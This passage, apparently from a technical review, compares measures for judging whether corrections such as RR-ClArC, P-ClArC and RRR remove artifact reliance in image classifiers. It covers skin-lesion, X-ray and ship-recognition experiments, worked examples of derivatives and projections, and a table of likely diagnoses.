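| | P-ClArC | 81% | 30% | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| | RRR | 77% | 59% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Timestamp | None | 93% | 42% | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| | RR-ClArC | 93% | 42% | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| | P-ClArC | 93% | 43% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| | RRR | 92% | 54% | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Brightness | None | 80% | 25% | – | 0.38 |
| | RR-ClArC | 80% | 31% | – | 0.00 |
| | P-ClArC | 80% | 32% | – | 0.16 |

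RR-ClArC reduces the derivative to zero for all three artifacts, as its loss is designed to do. Biased-test accuracy rises by four, zero and six points, respectively. With the timestamp, the corrected network's accuracy still drops from 93% to 42%, even though its derivative is zero. Head B of the two-number classifier also had a zero derivative and a large insertion effect.

RRR has the larger derivative for both artifacts it can handle and recovers far more accuracy, 32 points for the surround and 12 for the timestamp. Attribution mass is consistent with accuracy here, falling by about half under RRR and barely changing under the other two corrections. In the ViT of Pahde and colleagues, by contrast, attribution mass was the measure that did not reflect the improvement.

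Despite this result, RR-ClArC can improve a transformer. On the brightened hand X-rays, Pahde and colleagues used it with the pattern CAV to raise a ViT's biased-test accuracy from 38% to 61%, with a clean accuracy of 74%. Delta-TCAV fell from 0.47 to 0.06 alongside this improvement, whereas in another transformer the derivative fell to zero with almost no improvement.

### Swapping the hull of a ship

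The corrections described so far act on an artifact already identified, and the tests insert that artifact into whole images. *HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) compares heatmaps with a more local intervention, which replaces part of the object in an image with the same part of another object. Its classifiers recognise ship types. The superstructure, everything built above the hull, mostly defines the type, but a classifier can also rely on the hull, which looks similar across many types.

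To swap parts, they divide each ship into six cells, using a segmentation network to separate the hull from the superstructure and splitting the ship's length into forward, middle and aft thirds. They rotate and scale a second ship, the donor, to line up with the first, stretch the donor's cell to fit the corresponding cell, and cut it to the same outline. An inpainting step fills any remaining holes. The background and the other cells don't change, so the classifier's input is the original picture with, say, a different hull.

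The measure is the flip rate, the share of correctly classified images whose predicted class changes after the swap. Cutting and pasting alone can change the predicted class, so for the natural ship types Mohammad and Younis repeat each swap with a donor of the same type and subtract the resulting flip rate. The subtraction lowers the average effect per cell from 0.18 to 0.06, so about two thirds of the apparent reliance on a part came from the pasting and from ordinary variation between ships of one type.

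They trained ResNet-50 networks to tell two groups of ships apart by the superstructure, and created a known artifact by making the hull's appearance match the label in 90% of the training images. They used ordinary training and four other methods, with three random seeds for each. SUBG balances the combinations of hull and label, JTT gives extra weight to images that an earlier network misclassified, GroupDRO minimises the loss on the worst combination, and DFR retrains only the last layer on balanced data.

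In one version, the artifact was a red or blue tint on the hull. The table shows worst-group accuracy, where each group is a combination of hull and label, and the share of predictions that flipped when the researchers changed the tint.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Flip rate when the hull changes colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 0.39 |
| JTT | 41% | 0.34 |
| SUBG | 42% | 0.34 |
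| GroupDRO | 60% | 0.20 |
| DFR | 73% | 0.12 |

In a second version, they grafted one of two fixed donor hulls onto every ship and measured the flip rate by swapping in the other. They did this with three pairs of hulls. Depending on the pair, flip rates were 0.52 to 0.59 with ordinary training and 0.09 to 0.15 with DFR. Across all 45 networks, the flip rate correlated at −0.94 with worst-group accuracy.

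These two measures agree partly because they test almost the same thing. Worst-group accuracy is low when the network misclassifies ships with a misleading hull, and the swap puts a misleading hull on a ship that the network had classified correctly. Mohammad and Younis therefore also grafted on a third hull, which the networks had never seen, for one of the pairs. The flip rate fell from 0.79 under ordinary training to 0.08 under DFR with the familiar hull, but only from 0.23 to 0.12 with the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar hull thus suggests a much smaller correction, and the flip rate depends on the donor hull as well as on the classifier.

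Mohammad and Younis report that the heatmap results from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and RISE (which hides random parts of the image and records the output) differed by at most 0.05 across the training methods, while the flip rate varied by 0.27. That is the difference between 0.39 and 0.12 in the table, so the comparison probably concerns the tinted hulls and not the part swaps, for which the flip rate fell even further. Either way, an auditor relying on these heatmaps would have had little reason to prefer DFR to ordinary training.

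The part swaps give less dramatic results on natural images, where nobody planted an artifact. For 26 types of ship, the hull accounted for 46% of a ConvNeXt-Tiny network's sensitivity to swaps, with an interval of 41% to 52%. Mohammad and Younis then tested five debiasing methods that do not require knowing which images contain a misleading feature, including one that randomises the hull during training. None lowered the hull's share, though the experiment could not have detected a change smaller than about 4 percentage points. A sixth method, which swaps the background, raised the share from 39% to 46%. The hull's absolute flip rates stayed level under the first five methods and rose under the sixth.

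A high flip rate also doesn't mean that the hull decides the class. In 476 images with a hull from another type of ship, the network still predicted the superstructure's type in 73% of cases and switched to the hull's type in only 4.8%. In the rest, it predicted a third type.

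## Why the measures disagree after correction

Part of the disagreement is unrelated to correction, because the measures already disagree on the uncorrected two-number classifier, where their values are exact. The table lists these values for an image with the timestamp (a1 = 2, a2 = 3).

| Measure | What it measures | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion effect | Output change from printing the timestamp | 4 | 4 | 0.03 |
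| Ablation effect, a2 set to its clean value | Output change from removing the component along h | −4 | −4 | −0.03 |
| Directional derivative | Slope of the output at this image | 2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| TCAV score | Share of images where that slope is positive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| delta-TCAV | How one-sided the signs of the slopes are | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribution share, gradient times activation | Timestamp's share of the explanation, based on the local slope | 0.75 | 0 | 0.015 |
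| Attribution share, integrated gradients from zero | Timestamp's share of the explanation, based on the average slope | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.015 |

Head B has a slope of 0 and an attribution share of 0.67. Both are correct, because the slope describes a tiny change in a2 and the attribution share describes the whole output. Joshi and colleagues call the exact quantity a method targets its estimand, and point out that results become hard to compare across papers when one word refers to several estimands. "Reliance on the artifact" has this problem, since it could mean any row of the table. The insertion effect is the row that matches the definition of use. The ablation effect agrees with it here only because the timestamp moves the activations along h and in no other direction.

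A correction changes these quantities by different amounts, and it usually changes one of them by design.

### Corrections that optimise a measure

RR-ClArC penalises the derivative along h, so the derivative falls whether or not the network stops using the artifact. In Dreyer and colleagues' appendix, RR-ClArC has the lowest average absolute derivative in 11 of 12 settings. RRR lowers the gradients on the artifact's pixels, and these gradients are closely related to the relevance there. RRR has the lowest attribution mass, or ties for it, in all six settings where the artifact covers a definite region, but RR-ClArC has higher biased-test accuracy than RRR in all six.

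For the timestamp in the VGG-16, RRR cuts attribution mass from 0.20 to 0.07 and raises biased-test accuracy by 6 points. P-ClArC cuts attribution mass only to 0.16 but raises accuracy by 19 points.

The measure and the training target can be even closer for natural artifacts. The face photographs had no hand-drawn collar masks, so Dreyer and colleagues made masks by thresholding heatmaps of h, and RRR penalised the gradients inside them. If they also used these masks to compute attribution mass, which seems likely, the score covers exactly the pixels where RRR penalised the gradients and leaves out relevance on any part of the collar that the masks miss.

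P-ClArC fixes the component along h at its clean mean, so ablating h to the same value afterwards changes nothing. This would be true of any network and any direction, including a random one. A-ClArC optimises for a similar result by training the network on activations shifted along h, so the network learns to give the right answer under this kind of patch.

Even the optimised quantity needs careful definition. RR-ClArC's penalty applies to a weighted sum of the logits. With every weight equal to 1, it is

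(S₁ + S₂ + …)²,

where S_k is the derivative of class k's logit along h. Suppose the timestamp raises the melanoma logit at a rate of 2 and lowers the logit for a harmless mole at the same rate. The sum is 0 and so is the penalty, although the timestamp strongly affects the diagnosis. Dreyer and colleagues therefore set each weight to 1 or −1 at random for every image. The cross terms then average to zero, which leaves S₁² + S₂² + …, and this is 0 only if every derivative is 0.

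A good score on the measure that a correction optimises is weak evidence that the network uses the artifact less, because the score would improve even if h were wrong. A bad score is more informative because it means the correction did not achieve its objective. The vision transformers in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* satisfied the penalty easily. For the microscope surround and the timestamp, the researchers selected the weakest penalty strength they tried, and it still brought the derivative to 0.00, but biased-test accuracy hardly improved.

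### Before or after the projection

P-ClArC causes another problem because it inserts a step into the network, and the derivative depends on whether the auditor takes it before or after that step. Suppose the head is a1 + 2·a2, with h = (0, 1) and a clean mean of 0 for a2. The projection replaces a2 with 0, so the head receives (a1, 0) and outputs a1 for every image. Printing the timestamp still moves a2 from 0 to 3 before the projection, but it no longer affects the output through this layer.

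| Measure | Before the projection | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative along h | 0 | 2 |
| TCAV score | 0 | 1 |
| delta-TCAV | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output change when the auditor sets a2 to 3 | 0 | 6 |

The projection overwrites any change made to a2 before it, but a change made afterward goes straight into the head, which still multiplies a2 by 2. The two TCAV scores are opposites, and delta-TCAV is at its maximum both before and after the projection.

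This is true of P-ClArC in general. With h of length 1 and a′ for the projected activations, the derivative before the projection is

∇g(a′) · (h − (h·h)h) = 0

for every head. After the projection it is ∇g(a′)·h, which can have any value. In a real network, rounding errors would leave tiny positive and negative numbers instead of exact zeros, so the TCAV score before the projection could fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

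The papers that report TCAV scores for P-ClArC don't specify whether they took the derivative before or after the projection. Dreyer and colleagues define the derivative at the activations a(x) without mentioning the projection, as does *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. The pseudocode of Bareeva and colleagues inserts the projection as a separate step after the chosen layer, so "the derivative at this layer" could refer to the input or the output of that step.

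Dreyer and colleagues most likely took the derivative after the projection. An exact derivative taken before it would be 0 in all 12 of their settings, but their average absolute derivative for P-ClArC ranges from 0.30 to 13.79, in the paper's units. They probably didn't switch the projection off for the measurement either. P-ClArC doesn't change the weights, so its values would then be close to those of the uncorrected network, but in the EfficientNet-B0 trained on skin lesions the value is 13.79 with P-ClArC and 5.39 without correction. This is an inference, because a projection along a vector that is not scaled to length 1 would also leave a nonzero derivative.

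Software can also return the same derivative before the projection as after it. *DetoxAI* (Stępka, Sztukiewicz and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for correcting image classifiers that includes P-ClArC. Its code uses a detached copy of the activations to calculate the component it subtracts, so backpropagation treats that component as a constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the derivative, so in the example backpropagation would give 2 even before the projection, although moving a2 there and rerunning the network changes nothing. The toolkit's CAV code is credited to the repository of Dreyer and colleagues, but their projection may not work the same way, and it remains unknown where they took the derivative.

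If they took the gradient after the projection, P-ClArC's TCAV scores don't measure how much the network still relies on the artifact. The head's input no longer varies along h from image to image, so the head's slope in that direction never affects an output. This would explain why P-ClArC's scores are so weakly related to its accuracy.

### Directions that go out of date

An artifact direction is specific to one layer of one network. Further training can change what the earlier layers compute, so the old h may no longer point from clean images to images with the artifact. Suppose training moves the timestamp's signal from a2 to another activation, a3, which is 0 without the timestamp and 3 with it. The head becomes a1 + 2·max(0, a3 − 1). Printing the timestamp still adds 4 to the head's output, but the derivative along the old h is 0 and ablating the old h doesn't change the output.

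RR-ClArC avoids this by freezing every layer up to the chosen one. Dreyer and colleagues fit h at the last convolutional layer, so only the few layers after it can change. The frozen layers produce the same activations as before, so a probe detects the timestamp just as easily after the correction. RRR works on pixels and doesn't require frozen layers. Neither Dreyer and colleagues nor *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* specifies whether the h in the TCAV score after RRR comes from the original network or the corrected one.

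This could explain the VGG-16 in which RRR removed nearly all of the timestamp's effect on accuracy while delta-TCAV stayed at 0.30. Another explanation is that the derivatives shrank without changing sign. Dreyer and colleagues' appendix has a clear case of this in the EfficientNet-B0 with the timestamp, where A-ClArC barely lowered the TCAV score but reduced the average absolute derivative from 3.02 to 1.39. Accuracy almost completely recovered, which is consistent with the smaller derivatives.

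In the ResNet-18 trained on faces, by contrast, RRR moved the TCAV score for collars to the other side of 0.5 but barely changed the average absolute derivative, from 1.92 to 1.86. Either the network reversed its use of collars or the old direction now represents something else.

Refitting h in the corrected network and comparing it with the original h would help distinguish these explanations. Measuring derivatives along Δa, as Pahde and colleagues did, avoids the problem but requires pairs of images with and without the artifact.

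### What the direction leaves out

To first order, the part of the artifact's effect that passes along h is (w·h)(h·Δa), where w is the gradient of the head and Δa is the shift in activations that the artifact causes. RR-ClArC shrinks the first factor, and P-ClArC makes the second one zero. Neither correction reduces the effect of the part of the shift orthogonal to h.

Suppose a timestamp raises a2 by 3 and a third activation, a3, by 1, while h is (0, 1, 0). The cosine similarity between h and the true shift is 0.95. The head computes a1 + 2·a2 + 2·a3, so printing the timestamp adds 8. RR-ClArC trains the weight on a2 down to 0, but timestamps still accompany melanoma in the training images, so the ordinary part of the loss favors using a3 to detect the timestamp. If the weight on a3 grows from 2 to 8, the timestamp still adds 8, even though the derivative along h and the ablation effect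 are both 0. A heatmap might still reveal the problem, because the relevance would still fall on the timestamp's pixels.

Real estimates of h can miss much more than this. For band-aids in a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC 2019, Bareeva and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.41 between the pattern CAV and the true shift when they fitted the CAV to pairs of images with and without a pasted band-aid, and 0.17 when they fitted it to ordinary photographs. At 0.41, the part of the shift outside h is 0.91 times as long as the whole shift. In an EfficientNet-B0, the CAV from ordinary photographs had a similarity of −0.08, so it was almost at right angles to the true shift. In a VGG-16, Dreyer and colleagues found similarities above 0.9 between pattern CAVs and the average shift, but generally lower ones for individual images.

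This is also the most likely explanation for the vision transformers with a derivative of 0.00 and almost no recovery in accuracy. Saturation, as in Head B, is another possible explanation, but P-ClArC removes whatever passes along h whether or not the head is saturated, and it also recovered little biased-test accuracy in these transformers. Most of the artifacts' effect therefore seems to reach the output by a route other than h.

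An artifact's signal can also bypass the edited layer. The last convolution of a ResNet-18 is inside a block, and a skip connection adds the block's input to the result afterwards. Editing the convolution's output doesn't change the signal in the skip connection. If Dreyer and colleagues edited the network at this point, some of the artifact's signal could have remained after the correction.

### Damage that looks like a correction

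The estimate of h can also include class features unrelated to the artifact. In Bareeva and colleagues' test with ten artifacts on artificial birds, one artifact's direction in the EfficientNet-B0 had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the average feature direction of one bird class and −0.80 with that of another. Suppressing this direction therefore moves birds of unrelated classes towards or across the decision boundary.

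They illustrate this with points in three dimensions. Clean images of class 1 are centred on (0, 8, 0), and its two artifacts move the centre to (1, 8, 8) and (1, 1, 8). Class 2 is centred on (6, 1, 1) and has no artifacts. With the clean class 1 images as the reference, P-ClArC moves the centre of class 2 to about (5.8, 8, −0.7), which gives it a second coordinate typical of class 1. In their experiment, many class 2 points crossed the classifier's decision boundary, although its weights had not changed.

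The formula can also add an artifact instead of removing it. It gives every image the same value along h, which raises the value in images that started lower. Dreyer and colleagues think this is why P-ClArC improved a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet classes that react strongly to a timestamp, such as "scoreboard".

A correction can narrow the gap between clean and biased-test accuracy by lowering clean accuracy, so a small gap alone doesn't show that the correction worked. In the ResNet-18 that Dreyer and colleagues trained on skin lesion images with a hidden message, P-ClArC narrowed the gap from 25 points to 1. Biased-test accuracy rose by only 3 points, while clean accuracy fell by 21. The TCAV score stayed at 1.00.

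### What the cheap measures do better

One argument for derivatives and heatmaps is that measuring the insertion effect requires an artifact that the auditor already knows about and can add to a picture. In a clinic, usually nobody knows which artifacts the network has learned. Some artifacts are also hard to add, such as a collar to a portrait or a pacemaker to an X-ray. Derivatives need only the network and a set of images with and without the artifact, and heatmaps don't need that set.

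*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* strongly supports this reply. One of its methods, SpRAy, groups the images of a class by their relevance patterns and shows unusual groups to a person. In ISIC 2019, it found rulers in melanoma images and band-aids next to harmless moles. Once the auditor has a few examples of an artifact, an SVM-based filter CAV can rank all other images by h·a to find more. For pacemakers in a VGG-16, this ranking had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the best single neuron. Some high-ranking images that were not labeled as having a pacemaker did contain one.

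A heatmap of h·a also shows where the artifact is. In a ResNet-50, up to 74% of this heatmap's relevance fell on the inserted timestamp. The researchers converted such heatmaps into masks for RRR. In a VGG-16, RRR reached a biased-test accuracy of 94% or 95% with these masks and 96% with exact masks. The difference was larger in the ResNet-50, where accuracy was 76% or 77% with the heatmap masks and 82% with exact masks.

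The measures that take less effort can make the insertion test possible. Bareeva and colleagues used heatmaps of h to cut band-aids, skin markers and reflections out of real photographs and blend them into clean ones. Apart from errors in the cutting, each resulting pair of images differs only in the artifact.

This evidence supports using the low-compute measures to find artifacts, which is a different task from checking whether a correction worked. Even when used to find artifacts, they can miss important ones. For the vision transformer trained on HyperKvasir, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* used a method that groups predictions by the internal features that matter most to them. The timestamp was not the main feature of any group, although this network depends heavily on it.

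### Likely diagnoses

The table below matches patterns of results with their likely causes. The diagnoses and checks are inferences from the evidence above, and other causes can produce the same patterns.

| Pattern | Likely diagnosis | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative along h near 0, large insertion effect | The artifact acts through directions outside h, or the head is saturated | Ablate h on images with the artifact. If the output returns to its clean value, the head is saturated | RR-ClArC in a vision transformer: derivative 0.00, accuracy 93% without the timestamp and 42% with it |
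| TCAV score far from 0.5, small insertion effect | The derivatives shrank but kept their sign, or h is out of date | Report the average absolute derivative and refit h | A-ClArC in an EfficientNet-B0: TCAV score 0.90, but the timestamp lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points |
| TCAV score moves to the other side of 0.5 | h is out of date, or the artifact now counts towards the opposite class | Refit h and measure the insertion effect with its sign | RRR in a ResNet-18: the score for collars rises from 0.21 to 0.92 |
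| Attribution mass falls, insertion effect remains large | The artifact still counts against another class, or relevance elsewhere grew | Make signed heatmaps for the other classes and report total relevance on the artifact | Hesse and colleagues' penalty on the true class: attribution mass falls from 0.40 to 0.08, but the network recognises only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch |
| Attribution mass hardly changes, biased-test accuracy rises | Relevance fell everywhere by a similar factor, or features under the artifact receive it | Report total relevance on the artifact | RRR in a ResNet-50: the microscope's attribution mass falls from 0.55 to 0.53, while accuracy rises from 28% to 51% |
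| Ablating h changes nothing, large insertion effect | The correction already fixes the component along h, and the artifact acts through other directions | Patch the whole layer | P-ClArC in a vision transformer: accuracy 93% without the timestamp and 43% with it |
| Clean and biased-test accuracy almost equal, but clean accuracy fell | The correction damaged task features | Compare clean accuracy with that of the uncorrected network | P-ClArC in a ResNet-18: clean accuracy falls from 82% to 61%, and biased-test accuracy rises from 57% to 60% |
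| Ablation lowers accuracy a lot, small insertion effect | The removed direction contains task features | Ablate h on clean images | LEACE on film reviews: accuracy falls from 92% to 72%, but editing out the suspected words hardly changes the predictions |
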